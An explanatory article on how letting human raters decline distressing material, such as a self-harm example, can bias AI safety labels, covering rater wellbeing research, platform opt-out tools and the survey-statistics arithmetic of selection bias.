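# How letting human raters decline disturbing content affects AI safety labels

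## What safety labels are and why raters may decline to give them

Companies that build AI assistants pay people, called raters, to read what their models write and judge whether it is harmful. A safety label records a rater's judgment that a reply is harmful, that it is safer than another reply, or that the assistant should have refused. Developers train and test their models on these labels. Some of the material is distressing, so the task designer, who sets up the work and decides what to tell raters, often lets them avoid it. The labels on the most distressing material then come from the raters who were willing to read it.

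In an example item, a user writes that they have started hurting themselves again and that nobody knows, and asks how to look after the injury. The rater sees two replies and has to pick the less harmful one. One is a single-line refusal to discuss the subject, with the number of a crisis line. The other contains simple first-aid advice, a question about whether the user is safe right now, and a suggestion to call someone they trust.

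A preference pair is two replies to the same message, plus a record of which one a rater judged better or less harmful. If one reply is a one-line refusal and the other is longer, a rater who thinks a chatbot shouldn't take part in the conversation will pick the refusal. Another rater will think of a person who finally confided in someone and got one line back, and will pick the longer reply.

Developers have collected such pairs in different ways. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's early work on its assistant, in which crowdworkers (people who take on small paid tasks online) tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and then picked the more harmful ones. They also recorded how strong each preference was. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally,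 so the data they used did not distinguish strong objections from moderate ones. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a public safety dataset, raters first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm to decide whether it was safe. They then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters agreed on the safety label about 82 per cent of the time and on harmlessness about 61 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance when choosing between two answers.

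The pairs cover only a small part of what an assistant will ever write, so developers use them to train a second model that can score replies no rater has seen. This is the preference model (many papers call it a reward model). Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out the usual formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same message, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

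P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives about 88. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions best fit the recorded choices. If most raters picked the refusal in the self-harm item, the refusal will tend to get the higher score, and so, to some degree, will refusals of similar messages. Developers then train the assistant to write replies that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Other methods, as Lambert (2025) explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same labels but skip the scoring model and adjust the assistant directly on the pairs.

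An assistant may answer a request it should have refused, or refuse one it could safely have answered, such as a nurse asking what signs of self-harm to look for in a patient. The second error is called over-refusal. Developers long treated refusal mostly as a yes-or-no choice. OpenAI moved away from that with GPT-5. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the training reward penalises unsafe replies in proportion to how bad they are and gives credit for indirect help, such as pointing the user somewhere safer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that adds explanations and safer alternatives to refusals. This makes the rater's job harder, because judging whether a partial answer was careful enough is more subjective than recognising a refusal.

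### Two aims of labelling

How much it matters who does the rating depends on what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two aims. A task designer with a descriptive aim wants to find out what people think, for example to study how views of hate speech differ. A designer with a prescriptive aim wants raters to apply a written policy the same way every time, as when a social media company enforces its own content rules.

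Under the descriptive aim, the labels are a kind of survey. The designer has to define a target population, the people whose judgments the labels should represent, and get enough of them to answer. Röttger and colleagues think this takes dozens of raters per item, if not hundreds, and most datasets have far fewer. The smaller version of *BeaverTails* had one per item. If the people who would have objected to a reply never saw it, the labels leave out their objections, and the data doesn't show that any are missing.

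Under the prescriptive aim, it should not matter in principle which raters remain after others decline, because anyone who has learned the policy would give the same label. Röttger and colleagues tested how close good instructions can come to producing that agreement. They split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, another applied detailed guidelines on hate speech, and a control group had only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.20 for the group going by personal feeling, 0.78 for the group with detailed guidelines, and 0.15 for the control group, so a short definition did no better than asking people how they felt.

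Detailed rules make a label depend much less on the individual rater, but they don't remove that dependence entirely because no policy covers every case. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They fitted a simple model to each rater's labels to recover the rule that person seemed to be following. Some raters had misread the task and were marking down the user's words when they should have judged only the reply. Others had found real gaps in the policy. They labelled a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, although safety experts had labelled those replies safe. The longer reply in the self-harm item contains such a follow-up question.

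Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles for chatbot behaviour and had the model GPT-4o judge which of two replies each principle favoured, using pairs from two public safety datasets. The principles favoured different replies in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. Where the principles agreed, human raters in Anthropic's harmlessness data still chose the other reply 28.9 per cent of the time. The raters had not been given these principles, so they were not disobeying them, and GPT-4o's reading of a principle is open to dispute. Anthropic had chosen to "let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what harm meant, hoping that a varied crowd would make up for lighter checking. How varied the crowd is on the most disturbing items depends partly on who agrees to read them.

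### The case for letting raters decline

Raters can decline by staying out of the pool, passing over a task, skipping an item or quitting. They are given this choice because the work can hurt them. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) reports only a few recent studies of this harm and little agreement on what they should measure. Most of the figures are for content moderators, who review posts for online platforms. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that there is less public evidence about people who rank model replies.

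Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, recruited moderators through online professional networks and asked them to share the survey with colleagues. Of the 213 who started, 188 completed the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of psychological distress over the past week. Only 6.9 per cent scored in the healthy range, and 34.6 per cent scored in the moderate-to-severe range. (The second figure is sometimes given as 93.1 per cent, for instance in Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), *When Testing AI Tests Us*, but that includes mild cases.) Moderators who were exposed to distressing content daily scored worse than those exposed less than once a month, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and guilt over taking breaks.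 An open survey may also attract the people the job has hurt most. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the survey at one company, where 160 of about 200 moderators responded. A smaller but still large share, 24.4 per cent, scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and daily exposure was again associated with more distress.

In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) assessed moderators using questionnaires for specific disorders and, for some participants, clinical interviews. Of 166 moderators recruited through international contractors, mainly in Asia and Latin America, 25.9 per cent scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder and 48.5 per cent above the one for depression. In a smaller American sample, trained interviewers assessed 19 moderators and a comparison group of 26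 people who labelled ordinary data or worked in technical support. Three of the moderators had a current mood disorder, and none of the comparison group did. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire cut-off for post-traumatic stress disorder, but only one met the criteria for a diagnosis when interviewed. Nobody had assessed the participants before they took their jobs, so moderation may not have caused all of the moderators' symptoms.

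There is less data on people who work on AI systems. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI models by provoking bad output, and interviewed 22. Just over half of those surveyed labelled data, and more than three quarters had encountered material about self-harm. On average, they rated their sleep between fair and good and said nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare, but those with more weekly exposure reported worse sleep. One participant could no longer watch shows or listen to podcasts about crimes against children. An interviewee suggested asking new workers what they were comfortable with and offering them other assignments.

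That suggestion makes sense because the harm seems to fall unevenly. In Gauthier and colleagues' samples, negative habits of thought and a tendency to cope by avoidance predicted symptoms. The number of hours a day spent on distressing content did not, perhaps because most participants' hours fell within a narrow range. One rater may forget the self-harm item by lunch while another thinks about it for a week, and the raters have a better idea of which they will be than the task designer, who usually has no way of knowing. Consent matters too, since agreeing to read disturbing material means little if the rater cannot say no. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that employees who test their own company's models may not be in a position to refuse.

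All of these studies recruited people who were doing the work at the time, so they missed moderators who had already quit. Spence and colleagues raise this as a possible reason why time in the job did not predict distress. Safety labels may have the same gap, because the self-harm item goes only to raters who are still willing to read it. The raters who left might have been quicker to call the longer reply dangerous, or they might have seen what was wrong with the refusal. They might also have judged it just as everyone else did, in which case their absence only slows the labeling. If the people most troubled by the content leave, do the labels change, and if so, in which direction and by how much?

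## The points at which raters drop out

Raters can decline disturbing content, such as an item about self-harm, long before it reaches their screen. Some people never sign up for this kind of work. Others join a platform but opt out of upsetting tasks, pass over a task after reading its warning, skip the item, close the window halfway through, or eventually resign. The task designer usually sees only the submitted labels, and most of these exits leave no record, so nobody can say how many people dropped out at each point.

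### Joining and the opt-in filter

Many raters find work on online marketplaces. Prolific lists paid research studies open to the public, and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) lists small tasks of all kinds. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design tasks with sensitive content, 16 in industry and seven in universities. Nineteen had used Prolific and 17 MTurk. Some commercial services, such as DataAnnotation and Surge AI, admit people only after identity or employment checks and publish little about how they warn raters.

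People who never sign up because they have heard what the work involves leave no record. A task designer can compare the rater pool with census figures and find that it is, say, better educated than the country's population, but can't tell from this who stayed out because of the content.

People who do join are then asked explicitly about disturbing material for the first time. According to Prolific's guide for researchers, *How do I run a study with sensitive or disturbing content?*, anyone who shows participants such material should switch on the Harmful Content filter. Prolific then offers the study only to people who have said they are willing "to participate in studies which may contain harmful, graphic or upsetting content". Answering no carries no penalty, but it hides every study that uses the filter, including ones the person wouldn't have minded.

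This exit does leave a usable count. As researchers add filters, Prolific shows them how many participants still qualify, hiding the exact number only when it falls below five. A task designer could compare the counts before and after adding the filter to work out how many people it removed. Prolific doesn't ask designers to do this, and the count wouldn't show how the missing people judge content.

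The question also allows only a yes or no, so raters can't agree to read about self-harm but decline to see photographs of injuries, or the reverse. Prolific acknowledges that the question doesn't mention sexually explicit content, so people who answered yes may not have had it in mind. Researchers who show sexual material therefore have to name it in the study's keywords, description and consent form as well as using the filter. Otherwise, a rater who agreed to violent images could be shown pornography without warning.

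Qian and colleagues describe Prolific's tools for handling disturbing content as among the more developed. Prolific prompts task designers to say whether a study contains such content, and one of their interviewees found warnings easier to add on Prolific. MTurk relies on age limits and qualifications. Task designers can require its adult content qualification, which workers get by confirming that they are adults and agreeing to see material that may be offensive.

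Some task designers leave the filters off on purpose. P5, an academic in the interviews, didn't use Prolific's filter because the study needed workers who were somewhat sensitive. Another interviewee, P18, avoided screening questions so as not to lose people from marginalised groups, and also worried that heavy screening would shrink the pool and delay the project. P5's choice kept sensitive raters in, but it also meant that people who had told Prolific they didn't want such studies were offered one. It would also break Prolific's current rules, which include the filter on the checklist for every study of this kind.

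### The warning on the task page

People who pass the filter can still turn down a particular study. On Prolific, the researcher has to choose one of two warning types, "Exposure to explicit or disturbing content" or "Sensitive topics". Prolific also expects keywords that name what participants will see, such as graphic injuries or animal abuse. It gives "Moral and immoral behavior, emotional video clips" as an example of a warning too vague to help people decide whether to take part. If Prolific finds sensitive content in a study with no warning, it may pause the study and put the researcher's account on hold.

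According to Prolific's guide for participants, *Sensitive or disturbing study content*, the warning appears on the study's details page, and anyone put off by it can skip the study. Someone who has already reserved a place can return it without harm to their account. Either way, they lose only the fee for that study. Participants who skip the study leave no record, and a returned place shows that someone changed their mind but not why.

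How many raters decline a task depends on what the warning tells them, and task designers disagree widely about what it should say. In Qian and colleagues' interviews, P17 thought an honest description of the task was enough. P22 put words such as "toxicity" in MTurk's keyword field. P3 preferred a general notice that some material might be sensitive or controversial, and P16 warned workers that they might feel "fear and depression". The designers also disagreed about how much workers could tolerate. P1 assumed that most crowdworkers had already seen such content online, while P8 assumed that some had much lower limits and reviewed the content with colleagues to decide how much was too much.

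The paper opens with a composite case that illustrates risks described in press and academic accounts. A worker starts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages sent to a suicide crisis line. The worker finishes the task, loses several nights' sleep and writes to the task designer that they would never have clicked on it if they had known. A clear warning would have spared this worker the distress, but their labels would then be missing from the data.

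Several interviewees worried that a warning would affect their results. P3 said that for certain studies a warning would be a last resort because it could bias the experiment. P8 hedged the wording for fear of putting ideas into workers' heads, and described one approach as telling workers that the study was collecting opinions about a computer system. Prolific now lets researchers hide a study's purpose until the end only if participants have agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and researchers must still warn them beforehand about the type of content.

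A warning can change who takes part, and it can also change how the same people judge what they see. Suppose a task designer runs the self-harm item once with a warning and once without, and raters judge the longer reply more harshly without the warning. The people the warning had kept away may be stricter, or the shock of seeing the item unprepared may have made everyone stricter. The designer can't tell which from the labels alone, and it's hard to find out because there is usually no record of who turned away.

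Other interviewees thought that warnings improved the data. P1 gave workers detailed information about the content and thought this was one of the things that led to good labels. P19 thought that warnings and support built a reputation that attracted more engaged workers. All of this is opinion based on experience, since the study consisted of interviews and did not compare labels collected with and without warnings.

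### Choosing the topic

Some tasks let raters decide how disturbing the material will be. One was Anthropic's early red teaming, in which people deliberately tried to provoke its assistant into harmful replies. It ran between November 2021 and June 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 from MTurk and 17 from the freelance site Upwork.

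Each worker picked a topic and chatted with the assistant, usually for up to four turns, choosing the more harmful of two replies at every turn. At the end of each conversation, workers scored their own success from 0 to 4. Each task consisted of five conversations, and workers could do more tasks after finishing one.

The instructions warned workers that they might see sensitive content and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. No topic was compulsory, so at this stage a worker who didn't want to write about self-harm could write about something else without penalty. Because the data recorded only the topics workers chose, it didn't show which ones they had avoided.

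Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks, and about 80 per cent of them came from about 50 people, roughly 15 per cent of the team. A small group willing to keep provoking a chatbot therefore also made most of the choices between replies. Nothing in the study shows that the other workers stopped because of the content. They may have found the task dull or had better-paid work. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the heavy contributors had distorted the main results and found no significant effect. But those results concerned how hard different models were to attack, so the check couldn't show whether the less active workers would have picked different replies.

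Little is known about who the workers were. Only 115 of the 324 completed a survey about themselves, and about two thirds of those had a college degree, twice the share in the US population. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't link anyone's background to their attacks.

Anthropic asked reviewers to tag a random sample of 1,000 attack conversations with up to two of 20 topics each. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying, and bullying. Less common topics included child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and trafficking, terrorism, and animal abuse.

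The second list seems to contain topics people would rather not write about, but those topics could be rare for other reasons. Anthropic's example topics may have steered workers. It also paid MTurk workers per set of five conversations, which rewarded quick ideas. Some people reused a template that asked for an insulting term starting with a given letter, for one target after another.

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found that self-harm was also rare in ordinary use, appearing in only 0.04 per cent of prompts sampled from OpenAI's users. In a random sample from one of their experiments, hateful content was about twice as common as self-harm. The comparison is loose because these users, unlike Anthropic's workers, weren't trying to break the model. To tell whether workers avoided a topic or it was just rare,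 Anthropic would have had to offer them particular topics and count how many people turned each one down.

### Previewing and skipping an item

The reviewers who tagged those conversations had a different way to opt out. They first saw a preview of each conversation and could then skip it or go on to read and rate it. Anthropic considered reading other people's attacks potentially riskier than writing one's own, so it gave this work only to Upwork freelancers with whom it had a closer relationship. Because it paid them for their time, at least $20 an hour, skipping a conversation didn't reduce their earnings.

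A developer could easily count refusals at this stage, since the software has to load another conversation after every skip. Ganguli and colleagues describe the preview and the reasons for it but give no skip rate, either in their account of the method or in their section on worker safety. The datasheet, a standard form that documents the published dataset, doesn't give one either. The fields it lists for each conversation include the transcript, the scores and the tags, but none records a skip. The researchers answered "No" to the form's question about whether any information is missing from individual entries, but that answer doesn't cover skips, because a skip isn't an entry.

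The missing rate matters more because the reviewers often disagreed. Three of them rated how successful each attack had been, and Ganguli and colleagues call their agreement poor to fair. The highest Fleiss' kappa was 0.55, on a simplified yes-or-no version of the rating. At that level of agreement, replacing one reviewer with another could change the result for many conversations. Skipping may have affected the topic counts too. If reviewers skipped conversations about child abuse more often than conversations about lying, and nobody else reviewed them, the tags would undercount the topics people most wanted to avoid.

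Anthropic also asked reviewers how the work made them feel. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "afraid", and some reviewers wrote that the tasks were fun. These figures come from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people. Anthropic first sent the survey after ten tasks, or 100 conversations, so a reviewer who disliked the work and stopped before then may never have received it.

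Prolific now asks for something similar in any study that uses generative AI, because a researcher can't fully control what a model will show people. The researcher has to label tasks by type (such as violent or sexual) and severity (such as mild, moderate or extreme). Participants choose which tasks to do, and Prolific says skipping one "must never count against them". A safety study that follows these rules could produce a record of who skipped which tasks, sorted by type and severity, which is missing from Anthropic's study. Prolific doesn't require researchers to keep or publish such a record.

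### Quitting midway and silent withdrawal

Raters who quit in the middle of a task often lose pay. P22, one of Qian and colleagues' interviewees, told workers that leaving early would not affect them negatively, but also said that they would lose their pay if they left. Another interviewee, P5, was more careful and stopped workers partway through to ask if they wanted to continue. P7 asked for consent on a page before the task, and workers could decline without penalty.

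The record of a half-finished task reveals little about why the rater stopped. The rater may have been upset or bored, or the internet connection may have failed. P15 pointed out that the platform offered its feedback form only at the end, so people who left early never saw it. P16 adapted a survey tool so that a form popped up when someone tried to leave. P10 had stopped collecting feedback, believing that workers exaggerated their complaints.

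A rater who wants to stop but also wants to be paid can also stay and stop trying. They can click through without reading, write one word where the task calls for a paragraph, or give an answer they don't believe. This is harder to spot than the other exits because it produces a label. P13 noticed more short, vague answers after a poor warning, and suspected that some workers were trying not to think about what the task had reminded them of. When raters only choose which of two replies is less harmful, there is no written answer to show that they have stopped trying.

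The best available figures come from Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), who surveyed MTurk workers in the United States for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*. When asked which types of question would cause them "to decide to not complete a task", 23.7 per cent chose offensive content and 19.1 per cent chose questions about their own mental health. When asked separately which types would cause them to answer untruthfully, 20.4 per cent chose offensive content and 18.4 per cent chose mental health questions. The survey's example of offensive content was tasks that involve identifying harmful language, which is close to safety labelling.

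The first figure combines people who would skip such a task at the start with people who would quit partway. Neither question covered how often this happened, so a worker who had given a false answer once could tick the same box as one who always did. Huang and colleagues don't report how many workers fall into both groups, so the figures can't be added to give a total share of workers lost.

For their survey, Huang and colleagues accepted workers who had completed at least 100 tasks and had 97 per cent of their work approved, and took the first 207 who responded. They then dropped 59 responses as spam or incomplete, leaving 148, so each of the four percentages is based on only about 27 to 35 people. Anyone who gave up halfway because they disliked the survey's questions about sensitive topics would have been dropped as incomplete. The workers were also reporting on their own honesty, and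 52 per cent said that questions about age would make them answer untruthfully.

It isn't clear what an untruthful answer about offensive content would be. When the survey asked more generally why workers might lie, 79.6 per cent chose questions that felt like a privacy violation and 17.1 per cent chose fear that their answers would be used against them. A rater might call a slur harmful to avoid a record of having found it harmless, or might click at random to get away from the page. These are different behaviours, but both would count as untruthful in the survey.

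Checks on response time won't reliably catch either kind. When a task set a minimum time, 41.5 per cent of workers in the same survey said they filled it by doing other things. A rater can also have a chatbot do the reading. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on one MTurk summarising task used a language model. That task didn't involve disturbing content, but a rater who doesn't want to read the self-harm item could do the same, and the label recorded under their name would then come from another model.

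Approval rates give workers a reason to hide their reluctance. Many task designers on MTurk admit only workers with high approval rates, and workers in the survey were anxious about losing theirs. A careless answer can lower a worker's rate only if someone notices it.

### Contractors and the cost of saying no

AI companies also get labels from contractors who stay for weeks or months and may have to give up the job if they refuse the material. OpenAI's published policy tries to deal with this before the work begins. To build a system that detects sexual, hateful and violent text, self-harm and harassment, Markov and colleagues used raters whom outside vendors had chosen for their skill and willingness to do difficult work. Before opting in, the raters learned about the risks and counsellors vetted them. They kept the right to opt out at any point.

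This process is designed to select willing raters. The counsellors may have turned some people away, and others may have opted out later, but Markov and colleagues give no figures for either group. The selection may have mattered less than in Anthropic's study because OpenAI's labelling had a prescriptive aim. OpenAI wrote detailed definitions, discussed borderline cases with raters in regular sessions and audited the labels, whereas Anthropic hadn't defined harm for its workers.

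A right to opt out does little for raters who can't afford to use it. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in *Time*, reported that OpenAI had used outsourced workers at that rate to make ChatGPT less toxic. OpenAI's policy may cover different workers, so the article doesn't show that OpenAI broke it, but it does show how much pressure raters could be under to keep going.

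More recent reporting suggests that some contractors don't find out what the job involves until they are doing it. In September 2025 the *Guardian* reported on Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas whom a recruiter had contacted about a vaguely titled job as a writing analyst. She expected to be writing, according to the article's opening, which Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. Instead she rated the output of Google's Gemini models and sometimes had to flag violent and sexually explicit material. In an extract published by Briefly, in *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, she recalls that nobody warned her or asked her to sign a consent form. Without a warning, she could not decline the material before she started.

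OpenAI contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies choose their tasks with little information. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported for the technology site 404 Media that they pick a task from a dashboard and see the user's prompt only after clicking on it. Under their instruction guide, they should escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns". This work is separate from OpenAI's review of dangerous chats, and the guide's criteria for replies are that they be helpful, accurate and suitably warm. Escalation still gives contractors an approved way to pass on something like the self-harm item. If many do, the ordinary ratings will contain few such items, as much because of a company rule as because of anyone's reluctance.

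Contractors on Microsoft's Copilot compare two edited versions of a user's uploaded image, and many of the requests are sexual. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), which summarises another 404 Media investigation, quotes a message board where contractors discussed what they had seen. Some had come across content promoting anorexia, and one wrote "I recoiled". Contractors judged the edits on technical criteria, such as whether they followed the instructions and left the rest of the picture alone, so a contractor who found a request repellent could still have to decide which edit carried it out better.

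Journalists have established more about what contractors see than about what happens when one refuses to view it. Any contractor can resign but loses the income. Their employer will know when they left but may not ask why, and if the employer is a vendor, it may never pass the reason on to the developer who uses the labels. The labels they made before leaving can stay in the dataset while other people label the rest. Later labels in a long project may therefore be stricter or more lenient than earlier ones, even though nobody has changed the instructions.

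## How declining changes a label: the arithmetic

Selection bias is the difference between the label from the raters who took part and the label the target population would have given. Until the developer chooses that population, the bias is undefined, however many raters decline.

### Choosing the target population

The obvious group for raters to represent is the assistant's users, since they will read its replies, though most of them will never write anything like the message in the self-harm item. The general public also includes people who never use a chatbot but still have a stake in what it tells their children or friends, and census figures make it easier to check whether raters match this group. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) treats uneven participation in feedback as a problem in itself and proposes selecting or weighting raters by sortition,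 which means drawing people by lot.

A developer could instead ask the people a harm affects. For *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, parents judged whether replies were acceptable from a parent's point of view, and specialists reviewed replies about major mental illness and about using a chatbot as a therapist. The parents learned beforehand that they might read about grooming or sextortion. Any who then withdrew are missing from the data, though they belong to the target population. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety test covering several languages and countries, defines its target population by place. Three bilingual raters who have lived in the relevant place judge each reply against local law and custom.

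Under the prescriptive aim, the written policy determines which label is correct, so the best raters are those who apply it most reliably. For *ReasoningShield* (2025), three AI safety specialists labelled the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Three people can't represent the public, but this aim doesn't require them to. For the self-harm item, specialists are a good choice for judging whether a reply breaks the developer's rules, but people who have self-harmed are a better choice for judging which reply would have helped.

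Raters also need to know whether to judge for themselves or for others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset whose raters had to rely only on their own opinions. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them. Men's ratings averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women's averaged 0.98 and 1.21. If a task asks only "is this harmful?", each rater has to decide which of the two questions to answer.

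### One item and 100 raters

Suppose a developer offers the self-harm item to 100 raters and asks whether the longer reply is harmful. The example uses invented numbers and treats the 100 raters as the whole target population, ignoring people who never joined the platform. Sixty of the raters are not much troubled by the material. The other 40 find it troubling and are also more severe, meaning they call the same content harmful more often than other raters do. Willingness is the probability that a rater will label the item when offered it.

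| Group | Raters | Would call it harmful | Willingness | Labels given | "Harmful" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little troubled | 60 | 40% | 95% | 57 | 22.8 |
| Troubled | 40 | 70% | 40% | 16 | 11.2 |
| Everyone | 100 | 52% | 73% | 73 | 34.0 |

The fractions are averages over many such items. If everyone had answered, 52 per cent would have called the reply harmful. Of the 73 who answer, 46.6 per cent call it harmful. The bias is −5.4 percentage points, which changes the majority label from "harmful" to "not harmful".

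Survey statisticians have two standard formulas for this gap, and Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives both. He worked at Statistics Netherlands, and his first problem was people without internet access, whom a web survey can't reach. With decliners in their place, the formula is

bias = share declining × (mean of those who label − mean of those who decline)

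In the example, 27 raters decline, of whom three are little troubled and 24 are troubled. Eighteen of the 27, or 66.7 per cent, would have said "harmful". The bias is 0.27 × (46.6 − 66.7) = −5.4 points.

The other formula is for people who choose whether to take part. It gives each person a probability of doing so:

bias ≈ covariance of willingness and judgment / mean willingness

Covariance measures whether two things rise and fall together. If "harmful" counts as 1 and "not harmful" as 0, the average of each rater's willingness times their judgment is 0.34. The mean willingness times the mean judgment is 0.73 × 0.52, or 0.3796. The covariance is the first number minus the second, which is −0.0396. Dividing that by the mean willingness of 0.73 gives −0.054, the same 5.4 points.

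The two formulas agree because both equal L − M, where L is the mean judgment of those who label and M is the mean judgment of everyone. If d is the share who decline and D is their mean judgment, then M = (1 − d)L + dD, so L − M = d(L − D), which is the first formula. L is also the average of willingness times judgment, divided by mean willingness. Subtracting M from that gives the second formula, the covariance of willingness and judgment divided by mean willingness. Bethlehem writes "approximately" for the second formula because who takes part varies by chance.

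The first formula requires the decliners' judgments, which a developer rarely has. The second is more useful for seeing when there will be no bias. In *Working with Response Probabilities*, Bethlehem notes that this happens when willingness is unrelated to judgment or when everyone is equally willing.

If the two willingness rates are swapped and nobody's opinion changes, 95 per cent of the troubled raters and 40 per cent of the others label the item. That makes 62 people, of whom 58.4 per cent call it harmful, and the bias becomes +6.4 points.

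The swapped version is plausible. People who find something disturbing may volunteer to rate it because they want it stopped, while people who aren't troubled by it may decline because the task is dull. Bethlehem describes a Dutch book prize decided by a website poll in 2005. More than 90,000 people voted, and 72 per cent chose a new Bible translation that wasn't on the list of nominees, after Bible societies, a broadcaster and a newspaper had campaigned for it. Those voters took part because they felt strongly, but strong feelings about disturbing content could lead raters either to volunteer or to decline. A developer therefore can't assume the direction of the bias without evidence about who declines and how they would have judged the content.

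### What happens to a majority vote

Many datasets record only the majority verdict of a small panel. If each rater has probability p of saying "harmful", three raters drawn at random will produce a "harmful" majority with probability 3p² − 2p³. That probability is 53 per cent for the full pool, where p is 0.52, and 45 per cent for the raters who accept the item. Over 1,000 items like this one, panels drawn only from raters who accept would mark about 80 fewer as harmful than panels drawn from the full pool.

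Nobody could detect this effect in a single item, because verdicts from three raters are noisy even when nobody declines. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had people judge 3,000 tweets under five screen layouts, with three raters for each tweet in each layout. Agreement between the layouts' majority verdicts on hate speech, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa), ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. The share of hate speech labels also ranged from 26.8 to 33.5 per cent depending on the layout, a slightly bigger shift than declining causes in the example.

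A larger panel reduces random error, but when people decline as in the table, it also makes the wrong verdict more likely. With 101 raters drawn from a large pool of the same mix, the chance of a "harmful" majority is about 66 per cent if nobody declines and 25 per cent if people do. With 1,001 raters, the chances are about 90 per cent and under 2 per cent.

*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) seems at first to show the opposite. It covers ordinary language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, in which workers chose how much to answer. In two of the four datasets, the workers who answered most tended to be less accurate, and in the other two there was hardly any relationship. In one of the affected datasets, giving less weight to frequent answerers raised the accuracy of majority votes from 76.9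 to 80.9 per cent when each item had two labels. With eight labels the gain was smaller, from 89.6 to at most 90.8 per cent.

Extra votes helped there because the problem was largely careless workers, some of whom seemed to be guessing, and enough careful workers can outvote them. In the self-harm example, the willing raters are careful, but most of them disagree with most of the target population, and hiring more people like them won't change that.

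### How many decline, and how many are left

The number of raters who decline is a poor guide to the size of the bias. If both groups in the example were only 40 per cent willing, 60 raters would decline, but 52 per cent of the remaining 40 would still say "harmful". If instead only ten raters declined, but all ten would have said "harmful", 42 of the remaining 90 would say "harmful", or 46.7 per cent. Those ten would cause almost as much bias as the 27 decliners in the table.

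Raising participation can therefore make a label worse. If higher pay made every untroubled rater accept the item but persuaded none of the troubled ones, 76 people would label it, and the share saying "harmful" would fall slightly further, to 46.3 per cent. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn that in surveys, too, extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people to take part may increase the bias of some estimates.

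Lower participation raises the limit on how far the average judgment can be off. Bethlehem's formula for that limit is the standard deviation of the judgments times √(1/mean willingness − 1). For Statistics Netherlands' own surveys, which about 70 per cent of people answered, the limit was 0.65 standard deviations. In 2006 about 170,000 of some 12.8 million Dutch adults completed the web survey 21minuten.nl, and the limit there was 8.6 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no judgment one standard deviation is at most 50 percentage points, so a limit of 8.6 rules nothing out. The limit is about as uninformative for a safety label meant to represent the general public, because almost no one in that population has joined a rating platform and mean willingness is therefore close to zero.

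A large sample doesn't prevent bias either. Before the 2006 Dutch election, three web-panel polls of 1,000 to 2,500 people each missed the result by an average of 1.3 to 2 seats per party. A face-to-face survey of 2,600 people drawn at random from the population register missed by an average of 0.4.

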